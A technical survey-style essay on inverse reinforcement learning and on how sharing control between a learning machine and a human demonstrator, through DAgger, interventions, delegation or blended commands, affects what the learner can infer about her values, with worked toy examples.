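# Sharing control between a learner and a demonstrator to infer what the demonstrator values

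## What watching a person can and cannot reveal about their values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, is the problem of inferring what a person values from what she does. Economists have worked on almost the same problem for longer, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Researchers study IRL because people often cannot write down what they want in a form that a machine could use. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from earlier work, a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. There is no obvious formula for scoring either task, but most people can demonstrate both to a machine.

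Suppose such a robot shares a house with one person. It could spend a month watching her, or it could do part of the housework from the first day and let her take over when it is unsure, when she reaches for the controls, or at random. In the second arrangement, the robot sees fewer of her actions, but it sees them in situations it helped create. It is not obvious whether the robot would learn more about her values this way, or what burden the extra learning would place on her.

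The learner is the machine, and the demonstrator is the person, whom theory papers often call the "expert" or "human." In passive observation, the demonstrator controls every action in a fixed environment and the learner only records. This is the baseline for judging any scheme that shares control.

### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all the theory describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, each a full description of the house at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. A reward function r assigns each state or action a number for how much the demonstrator values it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

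A policy specifies the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value V(s) of a state s under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Under an optimal policy, the agent takes an action with the highest Q in every state.

A house with two rooms, a kitchen and a cellar, illustrates most of what follows. At each step the demonstrator stays where she is or changes rooms, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the kitchen gives a reward of 1 per step and she never leaves it, its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

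### The feasible set

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL runs the other way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and they began by characterising all the reward functions under which the observed policy would be optimal. This collection is the feasible set. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, restate the condition for two agents. With one agent, and rewards that depend only on the state, r is in the feasible set exactly when

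(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P is the table of transition probabilities when the demonstrator follows her own policy, Pₐ is the table when she takes action a instead, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP)⁻¹ r equals V, the value of every state under her policy. The bracket in front compares where her own action leads with where a would lead. The condition means that, from every state, her action leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any alternative would lead to. The current state's reward cancels out because she collects it whichever action she takes.

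Suppose that she stays in the kitchen, and climbs straight back up if she finds herself in the cellar. Then V(kitchen) is 10 r(kitchen) and V(cellar) is r(cellar) + 9 r(kitchen), so the whole condition reduces to r(kitchen) ≥ r(cellar). The cellar might be slightly worse than the kitchen, far worse, or equally good, in which case she does not care where she is. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so it belongs to every feasible set. Ng and Russell regarded this degeneracy as a key issue and suggested choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from other policies. That is a sensible way to get an answer, but the choice comes from the algorithm, not from anything the demonstrator did.

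### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

People make mistakes, and if we assume that a demonstrator always acts optimally, a single mistake can rule out her true reward function. The usual solution is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), with Q computed as if she acted optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows towards infinity she becomes optimal. For any finite β, every sequence of actions has a nonzero probability. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same argument for a closely related model, because people often deviate from optimal behaviour in complex tasks.

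With two options whose values differ by Δ, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where β measures how reliably she chooses. For Δ = 1, this is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The learner can use the formula to estimate βΔ from her choices. If she picks the first option 73% of the time, βΔ is about 1. The learner can't infer the level of the values, because adding 10 to both options leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also can't separate β from Δ, because someone who cares twice as much and is half as reliable chooses with the same probabilities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of research on travel behaviour, notes the same equivalence between rescaling the reward and rescaling the noise, which is why theorists usually treat β as given.

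A demonstrator's mistakes can reveal how much more she values one option than another. An optimal demonstrator always takes the better option, however large the gap in value, so her choices show only the order. A Boltzmann demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when the gap is larger, so her error rate measures the gap. This works best with plenty of data. At βΔ = 5, she errs about once in 150 choices, so a learner that watches 100 choices has roughly an even chance of seeing no errors, which would leave it little evidence against a much larger gap.

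The learner's model also depends on an assumption about what the demonstrator believes. If she avoids the cellar because she wrongly believes it floods, the learner will infer that she dislikes cellars.

### What unlimited data leave open

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out, up to changes that never alter behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determined how far this holds for a range of data sources. They treat a source as a function from the true reward function to the data. If two reward functions produce the same data, the learner cannot tell them apart however long it watches, and the reward function is only partially identifiable.

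Watching a person cannot reveal whether their rewards differ by potential shaping, which adds a number Φ(s) to the reward in each state s and subtracts the discount factor γ times the expected Φ of the next state. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, these terms cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. In the two-room house, where γ is 0.9, suppose Φ is 1 in the cellar and 0 in the kitchen. Going down then reduces the reward by 0.9, each further step in the cellar adds 0.1, and coming up adds 1. A trip down and straight back adds −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0 in total, and so does a trip with a longer stay. A woman who hates the stairs down but likes the cellar, in these amounts, therefore behaves exactly like one with neither feeling.

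*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) sets out the general result, which goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar. If a demonstrator is noisily rational and rewards depend on states and actions, her behaviour determines the reward function only up to potential shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". Narrowing it further requires an assumption from outside the data. One such assumption is that rewards depend on the state alone. In the two-room house, this rules out the explanation involving the stairs and leaves only a constant unknown, though it may leave more unknown in other environments. Economists more often assume a value for the reward of one action in each state. The remaining rewards then follow from her choice probabilities, the transition function and the discount factor. But if the assumed values are wrong, the result is a wrong reward function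 that fits her behaviour just as well.

Skalse and colleagues found that a learner cannot detect potential shaping of the reward from a Boltzmann policy. When rewards may depend on the next state, the learner also cannot tell how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, only the average. An optimal policy reveals much less, because the learner cannot detect any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal.

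If an optimal demonstrator starts in the kitchen and never enters the cellar, recordings of her contain nothing about what she would do there. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in such unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as going there doesn't become attractive. The cellar could still have a high reward if the reward on the stairs were low enough. Given unlimited time, a Boltzmann demonstrator eventually visits every state that can be reached, so her recordings lack only the unreachable ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this analysis to much more general state and action spaces, where the reward is determined up to potential shaping and any changes in states that her behaviour has no chance of reaching.

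How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner is for. If it only needs an optimal policy for the same house, most of the ambiguity is harmless, because all the candidate reward functions lead to the same actions. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the consequences of actions change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards may depend on the next state, the learned reward function can imply any value for actions whose effects differ between the place of learning and the place of use. A household robot with a weaker grip than its owner arguably has this problem from the start, because the same action can have different effects when the robot does it.

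### Demonstrators with a known shortfall

Watching an optimal demonstrator reveals that the options she rejects are no better than the ones she takes, but not how much worse they could be. The learner can limit that difference by also watching someone who takes the rejected options, if it can bound his losses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for an optimal expert alongside others whose maximum shortfall the learner knows. Suppose a housemate always heads for the cellar and stays there, losing at most 0.9 in total value by the owner's standards. His shortfall is 9 times the difference in reward between the rooms, so the feasible set shrinks from rewards that make the kitchen at least as good as the cellar to those that make it better by at most 0.1 per step. A housemate who copied the owner exactly would add no information,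 so the useful ones are those who behave differently but do nearly as well.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dropped the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared upper bound on how far she falls short of optimal. Each bound is a linear constraint on the reward function, and the learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set. The set is certain to shrink if her bound is smaller than the share of her discounted time spent on state-action pairs not yet covered, divided by the number of pairs already covered. With 50 pairs covered and a fifth of her time spent elsewhere, her bound would have to be below 0.004, on a scale where all the rewards sum to 1. This condition is demanding, but the set may also shrink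 when it isn't met.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated demonstrators in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. They measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short under the inferred reward function. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward function to the pooled behaviour, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. Demonstrators who together cover the task can therefore make up for their lack of individual skill, at least when the bounds on their losses are right. But setting a bound on how much someone loses requires some knowledge of what is valuable, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a bound may not be available. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward function, and no bound can exclude a constant one.

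### Copying and inferring

A learner can also copy a person's actions without inferring their values. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a rule from states to actions and does not assume that the actions are good. The rule gives little guidance in situations unlike those recorded, whereas a reward function can still rank options that nobody has tried. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

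*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a learner that infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and uses it to choose its actions. The paper proves that this learner performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a machine has understood what someone wants.

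### Three measures of "more information"

A claim that shared control is more informative than passive observation can mean at least three things.

One source of data is more informative than another if it rules out every reward function that the other rules out, and some others, leaving a smaller feasible set. This comparison doesn't use probabilities. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, and Skalse and colleagues show that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone. They add that most sources appear to leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays fixed, and that data from several environments could help.

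Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 how to turn prior beliefs and observed actions into a probability distribution over reward functions. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which the actions reduce the uncertainty in that distribution. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between tea and coffee, and the learner thinks it equally likely that her reward for tea is 1 higher or 1 lower than her reward for coffee. One choice gives the learner 0.16 bits if she is a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1, and a full bit if she is optimal. If the learner already knows that she prefers tea, but thinks a gap of 1 and a gap of 3 equally likely, the Boltzmann demonstrator's choice gives 0.07 bits and the optimal demonstrator's gives none.

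A learner can be judged by how few demonstrations it needs or by its regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy it could have followed if it had known the reward function. Regret is the measure closest to what the demonstrator cares about, and it includes the reward she loses while the learner is still inferring that function.

Information gained, the size of the feasible set and regret often don't improve together. Under the Boltzmann model, no finite set of observations strictly rules out any reward function, so the learner can gain information while the set of possible reward functions stays the same size. Abbeel and Ng's learner achieves low regret but may leave the feasible set large. Poiani and colleagues shrink the set by adding experts, but they also proved that estimating it is then statistically harder than with a single expert, so the learner may need more samples.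 A robot that will never work in the cellar doesn't reduce its regret by learning how its owner likes the shelves there. If it will work there, it could start on the shelves itself, hand over control halfway and see whether she puts the jars back. This could reveal a preference that a month of watching her in the kitchen might never show, but she has to go down to the cellar, and the trip counts as regret.

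## How control is divided and what the learner then sees

The robot that starts on the cellar shelves and hands over halfway chooses when to hand over. Its owner could choose instead, the timing could be decided by a coin toss, or both parties could act at once. These arrangements differ in whose action takes effect and in what the learner can record, and both differences affect what it can infer about the owner's reward function.

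### Who decides, and what the learner records

The simplest way to divide control is to choose at random, at each step, who acts. The system executes the demonstrator's action with the handover probability h, and the learner's action otherwise. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) uses this arrangement in DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm. In DAgger, the demonstrator also names the action she would have taken in the states where the learner acted, so the record contains one of her choices per step whatever h is. A learner that records only the actions she carries out gets a choice from her on a fraction h of the steps.

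People find it hard to name actions that never take effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that at h = 0 the person gets no feedback on her choices. At intermediate values of h, the constant switching can feel like a lag in the controls, and people change how they steer to compensate.

In turn-taking, both parties know the order in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a learning phase in which person and robot alternate, followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. In the paper's general model, both act at every step. In both cases, all the actions take effect and each party sees the other's. Real robots may see less. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues) reports that when a person controlled a robot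 for part of a task, the robot often lacked information about what the person had changed or finished during that time.

In an intervention, the demonstrator decides when to take control. In Kelly and colleagues' method, she watches the learner, takes over when she judges that it has entered an unsafe situation, and keeps control until she hands it back. The learner stores only her actions from those stretches. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) stores every step and leaves her action blank wherever she let the robot continue. An emergency stop gives the learner the least information, because it learns that she stopped it but not what she would have done. Systems also use the same takeover differently, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes some that treat it as a corrected action, as a sign of how far she trusts the robot, or as a negative reward.

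In delegation, the learner decides when to hand over control. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has one extra action, which passes the current step to an advisor, and it observes the advisor's action only on those steps. The advisor therefore does not have to watch all the time, which is the reason *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) gives for letting a robot ask for help.

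With blended commands, the person and the robot share control throughout, with no handover. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), the person moves a joystick, and the robot infers her goal from that input and executes its own action, taking both the goal and the input into account. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) executes a weighted average of the two commands and trains the robot on that average. For example, if the weights are equal, she pushes fully to the right (1) and the robot would stay put (0), the training data contain 0.5. That may be fine for learning the task, but a learner trying to infer her reward function would mistake a firm push for a gentle one unless it had also stored the weights and its own command.

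Finally, the learner can announce its policy before the demonstrator acts. In the scheme of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the learner commits to a policy at the start of each episode. The demonstrator sees it and chooses her own, and both then act until the episode ends. The learner observes either her complete policy or just the states and actions of that episode. Observing her complete policy is realistic only if the episode is long or the learner repeats the same policy many times.

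### The likelihood of a mixed trajectory

However control is divided, the learner sees a sequence of states and actions, in which the demonstrator took some of the actions and the learner took the rest. To update its beliefs about the reward function r, the learner needs the probability of that sequence under each candidate r. This is the product of the probabilities of each change of state, each choice of controller and each action.

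Most of these factors are the same for every r. The physical effects of an action don't depend on what the demonstrator values. The learner doesn't know r, so it can only base its actions on what it has already seen. A coin is equally ignorant. Factors that don't vary with r cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(r | trajectory) ∝ P(r) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ, mₜ, r),

where the product runs over the steps t at which the demonstrator chose an action. Here π is her policy, sₜ is the state and mₜ is what she expects the learner to do. Actions that she names without carrying them out, as in DAgger, count as well.

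If the demonstrator also decides when to take over, the product gains a factor for every step at which she could have intervened. That factor is the probability, given sₜ, mₜ and r, of the choice she made, either to take over or to leave the learner alone.

The expectation mₜ is easy to handle when the learner has announced its policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues use a Boltzmann demonstrator whose Q-values account for that policy. Otherwise the learner has to estimate what the demonstrator expects. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that she must decide whether to intervene before she sees the robot's next action, and they train a second neural network to represent her prediction of that action.

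Suppose the learner and a demonstrator take turns making one drink each morning, and the learner initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. When she makes the drink, she makes the one she prefers 80% of the time. Over four mornings, the learner makes coffee twice and she makes tea twice. Her two choices have probability 0.8² = 0.64 if she prefers tea and 0.2² = 0.04 if she prefers coffee, so the learner should be 94% sure she prefers tea. If the learner counted its own two coffees as her choices, they would cancel out her two teas, and it would still be only 50% sure.

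### When a learner treats its own actions as evidence

This mistake is easy to make with a model that predicts the next action from past ones, because the sequence may not show who took each action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on her choices, but not told what she knew, gives each box a probability of one half. If the model then picks a box at random and updates as though the expert had picked it, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

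Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They correct it by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a) in causal notation, meaning that someone set the action without the knowledge that would normally inform it. The factor for that action then drops out of the update, just as the learner's actions drop out of the formula above, and the probability stays at one half until the model looks inside the box.

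The error can persist despite a good deal of contrary evidence. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the model treats the play as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six. A loss therefore doubles the odds, and a win raises them even more. Models that made this error settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of twenty rounds. In three runs without the error, the model was playing the best machine almost every time by the end. Six runs can only illustrate the problem, but the arithmetic explains why a model that makes the error gets stuck.

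How much damage the error does depends on where the evidence comes from. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) predicts little damage when the consequences of actions reveal most of what the expert knew, and a lot when her choices do. In IRL the damage should therefore be large, because the learner never sees rewards and the expert's choices are its only evidence. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) calls the result "latching", meaning that the learner settles too quickly on a wrong explanation because it keeps confirming its own early guesses.

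The learner's actions still matter as context. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which a person writes the first and third words and a model writes the second. The second word is no evidence about what the person has in mind, but it affects the probability of the third word, which is evidence. Similarly, if the robot puts a jar on the top shelf, that is no evidence that the owner wants it there, but whether she then moves it is evidence of what she wants.

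### Four routes to different evidence

The learner's own actions drop out of the likelihood, so sharing control can change the evidence only through four factors: the states reached, the environment the demonstrator plans for, the timing of a takeover, and the demonstrator's reasons for acting.

The learner's actions can lead to states that the demonstrator would not have reached alone, such as the half-finished shelves in the cellar. This doesn't help the learner if the demonstrator would have reached every state anyway, and it can waste the demonstrator's time if the new states don't matter.

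She may also act differently in a familiar state because of what she expects the learner to do next. If she knows that the robot will carry the jars back upstairs, a trip to the cellar takes her less effort, and her decision to go or stay depends more on what she thinks of the cellar and less on the carrying. This is why Kleine Büning and colleagues describe the learner as a designer of environments. Each policy the learner announces gives her a new table of transition probabilities, averaged over what the learner might do. The reward function stays the same, so her behaviour under several policies has to fit a single r.

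The timing of a takeover is evidence of what the demonstrator values because it depends on how bad she thinks it would be to let the robot continue. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, a person with a particular action in mind takes over with probability Φ(G − c). Here G is the value of her action minus the average value of what she expects the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 1, she takes over 16% of the time when G is 0 and 84% of the time when G is 2. In their example, a robot arm is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, and she is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Leaving the robot alone is also evidence, because it suggests she expected its action to be good enough that intervening wasn't worth the effort.

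A supervisor's choice of when to intervene may be weak evidence of what they value. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) simulates a spacecraft whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A learner can avoid every stop by landing well, or by never going near the ground. If the supervisor stopped every action that differed from a single optimal policy, only that policy would avoid every stop. Real supervisors are much less precise. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections.

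Her reasons for acting can change as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if no robot existed. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may accept a lower reward now to show it something, such as where she keeps the spare coffee. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) suggests that a person may also let go of the joystick once she sees that the robot has guessed her goal. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people who can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly keep steering. A pause can therefore be a sign of agreement with one robot and not with another. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user does not adapt her actions to the assistance, which keeps the inference simple but will mislead the robot if she does adapt.

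### Why the best schedule cannot lose and a fixed one can

A schedule is a rule that decides who controls the next step, given everything that has happened so far. Passive observation is the schedule in which the demonstrator controls every step. If the learner can choose any schedule, the best one must yield at least as much expected information as passive observation, because passive observation is one of the choices. The same argument applies to regret, as long as it is measured over the same period for both schedules.

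This inclusion argument applies to several of the schemes above. Kelly and colleagues note that DAgger with h = 1 is behavioural cloning. The learner in Kleine Büning and colleagues' scheme could announce the same policy in every episode, which would reduce the scheme to ordinary IRL in one fixed environment.

The argument is sound but guarantees little. It assumes that a demonstrator who is always in charge behaves as she would if sharing control were not an option. It applies to the best schedule, which the learner can find only with a good model of the demonstrator and enough computing power. Even the best schedule may teach the learner no more than watching would. The argument does not cover a fixed mixture, such as a fair coin toss at every step, because the learner can't switch back to watching when mixing doesn't help.

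The person who makes a drink every morning is a counterexample. The learner starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether she prefers tea or coffee. Her first choice, which matches her preference 80% of the time, reduces this to 0.72 bits on average, so the learner gains about 0.28 bits. If a fair coin decides who makes the drink, and the learner records only the drinks she makes, it sees her first-morning choice half the time and gains about 0.14 bits on average. Over ten mornings, it gains 0.93 bits if she always makes the drink and 0.74 bits if the coin decides.

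Mixing control can only lose information here because none of the four ways it could help applies. Every morning presents the same state, and the learner's drink has no effect on the next day. The coin determines who acts, and the demonstrator chooses the same way whether or not the learner had the previous turn. Leaving her in charge every morning gives the learner the most information, so the inclusion argument holds with equality.

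The coin reduces the information the learner gets per morning, but each choice she makes is as informative as before, so the coin is no disadvantage if her effort is scarcer than time. The loss also disappears if she names her choice every morning, including when the learner makes the drink. But if the learner records only the actions she takes herself, a fixed mixture can beat passive observation over the same period only if each recorded action carries, on average, more than 1/h times as much information. That is more than twice as much at h = 1/2 and more than ten times as much at h = 1/10.

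Even in this example, the schedule that minimises expected regret can differ from the one that gives the learner the most information. She makes the wrong drink one morning in five. After seeing her make tea on the first two mornings, the learner is 94% sure that she prefers tea. If it took over and made tea, it would get her the right drink more often than she does. That would lower the expected regret, but the learner would find out nothing more about what she likes.

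## Handing control back in situations the learner has reached

The best-known scheme for mixing control comes from imitation learning, which aims to act as well as the demonstrator, not necessarily to find out what she values. The scheme addresses compounding error, a weakness of behavioural cloning. When a cloned policy acts alone, one mistake can take it to a state that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another.

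Ross and colleagues trained a controller to copy a person's steering in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, and counted how often the kart fell off. Recording more laps did not help, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show the controller how to recover from its mistakes.

Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states she visits. The learner's total cost can then exceed hers by up to T²ε, because the chance of at least one disagreement is roughly Tε, and one disagreement can raise the cost of every remaining step, of which there are at most T. If T is 100 and ε is 0.001, the bound is 10, a tenth of the highest possible total cost. Researchers have constructed problems in which the cost does grow with the square of T.

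### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the demonstrator's choices in the states that the learner reaches. In the first round, she usually controls every step, and the learner trains on her actions as in behavioural cloning. In each later round, she and the current learner share control at random, with handover probability h, and she labels every state with the action she would take. DAgger adds these labelled states to those from earlier rounds and trains a new policy on all of them. After the last round, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

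Pooling the data from every round matters because the states the learner reaches change whenever its policy does. A policy trained only on the latest round could correct recent mistakes but repeat earlier ones. With pooled data and a suitable loss function, the average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, a property called "no regret".

The handover probability h falls from round to round, for instance by half each time. It starts high because a barely trained learner gets into many situations that a better one would avoid, and labels for those are of little use. It has to fall because the learner will eventually act alone. The chance that the demonstrator controls at least one of the T steps in a run is at most Th, so the proof can treat a mixed run as similar to the learner's own only once h is below 1/T. If T is 100 and h halves every round, this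 happens in the eighth round.

Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator makes all the choices after it. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has a total cost that exceeds the demonstrator's by at most uTε plus a constant. If the cost of interest is the learner's error rate itself, the bound simplifies to Tε plus a constant. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the main term is 0.2, compared with 10 for behavioural cloning.

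This comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because ε does not mean the same thing in both bounds. For DAgger, it is the error of the best available policy on all the pooled states, including awkward ones that the demonstrator would never have visited. The guarantee depends on how low an error the learner can achieve on those pooled states, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out. The advantage also disappears if u is close to T, as it would be on a cliff path where one wrong step is fatal. The simplest version of the proof assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a fixed number per round, the number of rounds required for the guarantee grows with the square of uT.

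With DAgger collecting one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

### Labels and handovers

In DAgger, the learner learns from the labels, while the handovers only influence which states a run visits. In the kart experiment, the person gave up control after the first round and only supplied labels from then on. Ross and colleagues tested handovers in Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. On stages about 4,250 units long, the character travelled 3,030 on average when h halved every round, and 2,980 when h dropped to zero after the first round. This small difference may come from early learners that got stuck against an obstacle and kept producing the same state until an occasional handover freed them. When h fell by only a tenth per round, learning was considerably slower.

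When a demonstrator takes over, her first action shows what to do in a state the learner reached. If she keeps control, she steers towards states she chooses, and her actions become less informative about the learner's mistakes. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) raises this as a drawback of variants in which the person decides when to take over. But a long takeover shows a whole recovery, and the demonstrator doesn't have to name actions that are never carried out.

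### Two rooms and two drawers

A demonstrator's choices reveal more about her values in some new states than in others. Suppose that in each episode, the learner or the demonstrator chooses room A or room B of a house, and then one of them opens a drawer in that room. Room A has one drawer and room B has two. The learner thinks the demonstrator is equally likely to prefer either drawer in room B. The demonstrator acts optimally, and she likes room A so much better that she always goes there.

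If the learner only watches, it never sees the demonstrator in room B and learns nothing about her preference between the two drawers, however many episodes it records. Now suppose she controls each step independently with probability h, and the learner picks rooms at random. The learner sees her preference only if it controls the first step and picks room B, and she then controls the second step. The probability of this is (1 − h) × ½ × h, which is highest at h = ½, where it equals 1/8. At that value, the chance that at least one of 20 episodes reveals her preference is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%.

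Labels would speed this up, because she could name her drawer even when the learner controls the second step. The probability per episode would then be (1 − h)/2, or ½ if she never takes control. But DAgger would reveal nothing here, because its learner trains on her actions instead of picking rooms at random. After the first round it goes to room A every time, so no label ever comes from room B. DAgger collects new labels where the learner makes mistakes, and a learner that has copied her well makes few.

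A learner that knows it is uncertain about the drawers can walk to room B and hand control to the demonstrator. This reveals her preference in one episode but requires one visit to a room she likes less. With the fair coin, it takes eight episodes on average, including two visits to room B, because she has control in only half of those visits.

The example favours mixing in several ways. If she could easily walk back to room A after the handover, she would, and the learner would learn only that neither drawer is worth staying for. And if she sometimes went to the wrong room, watching her would eventually reveal her preference too. Suppose she goes to room B by mistake with probability p whenever she chooses the room. A learner that only watches then sees her open a drawer there with probability p per episode. With the fair coin, the probability is 1/8 + p/4, which is higher only if p is below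 1/6.

Handing over control in a new state can also be uninformative. In the earlier example of a house with a kitchen and a cellar, the reward depended only on the room. The learner could go down to the cellar and hand control to the demonstrator there, but it could have predicted that she would climb back up to the kitchen.

### Interaction compared with recordings

The bounds T²ε and uTε take the error ε as given, so they don't show how much data each method needs. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, worked this out for tasks with a finite number S of states, in which the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step. They assume the task is recoverable, meaning u is small. With N episodes of interaction, the learner can reduce its shortfall, the total reward it loses relative to the demonstrator,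 to the order of uST/N. With N recorded demonstrations and no interaction, the worst-case shortfall is at least of the order of ST²/N. The ratio between the two is T/u, so if T is 100 and u is 2, the learner may need about 50 times as many recordings as interactive episodes for the same shortfall.

The proof uses a bad state that only one action leads out of. The demonstrator never enters this state, so recordings of her don't show which action that is. An interactive learner that enters the state can ask her and remember the answer. If the task isn't recoverable, interaction loses this advantage, and the shortfall can grow with T² even for a learner that asks at every step.

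*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) is much less favourable to interaction. In its main setting, the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner has a finite list of M candidate policies that includes hers. The learner clones her by training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving her actual action a low probability. After n demonstrations, the clone's shortfall in reward is very likely to be at most a constant times R log M / n, where R is the highest total reward possible in an episode. Episode length affects this bound only if it raises R or M.

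The learner and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. An episode with a disagreement loses at most R. Foster and colleagues show that the chance of disagreement falls in proportion to log M / n, however long the episodes are. They also construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which no method can improve on cloning by more than a constant factor, even if it interacts and mistakes are easy to undo.

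This is consistent with the result from Rajaraman and colleagues. If the demonstrator's rule can change at every step, the number of candidate policies grows exponentially with T, so log M grows with T, and interaction can help. But most practical systems use the same network at every step, and for these Foster and colleagues find that interaction has no general benefit in how performance depends on task length. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with episode length. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex policy.

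Foster and colleagues then look for special cases in which interaction does help, and one closely resembles the two rooms. They add a state to their hard task in which the demonstrator's action reveals which candidate policy is hers. She never goes there, so recordings don't show it, and DAgger never goes there either. A learner that deliberately visits this state can identify her policy after a few episodes, while the shortfall of DAgger and of every offline method can still be on the order of T/n. Foster and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived. It also differs from the two rooms because the special state reveals how the demonstrator acts on her usual path, so visiting it improves the imitation. Her choice of drawer in room B has no effect on what she does in room A, so knowing it is useful only if the learner will someday have to act in room B.

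### Counting the demonstrator's effort

These comparisons count whole episodes, although labelling one state takes much less work than labelling a thousand. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner runs its current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the demonstrator to label it, and updates the policy immediately. Successive states in an episode tend to be similar, and they all come from the same policy, so labels are more useful when spread over many runs.

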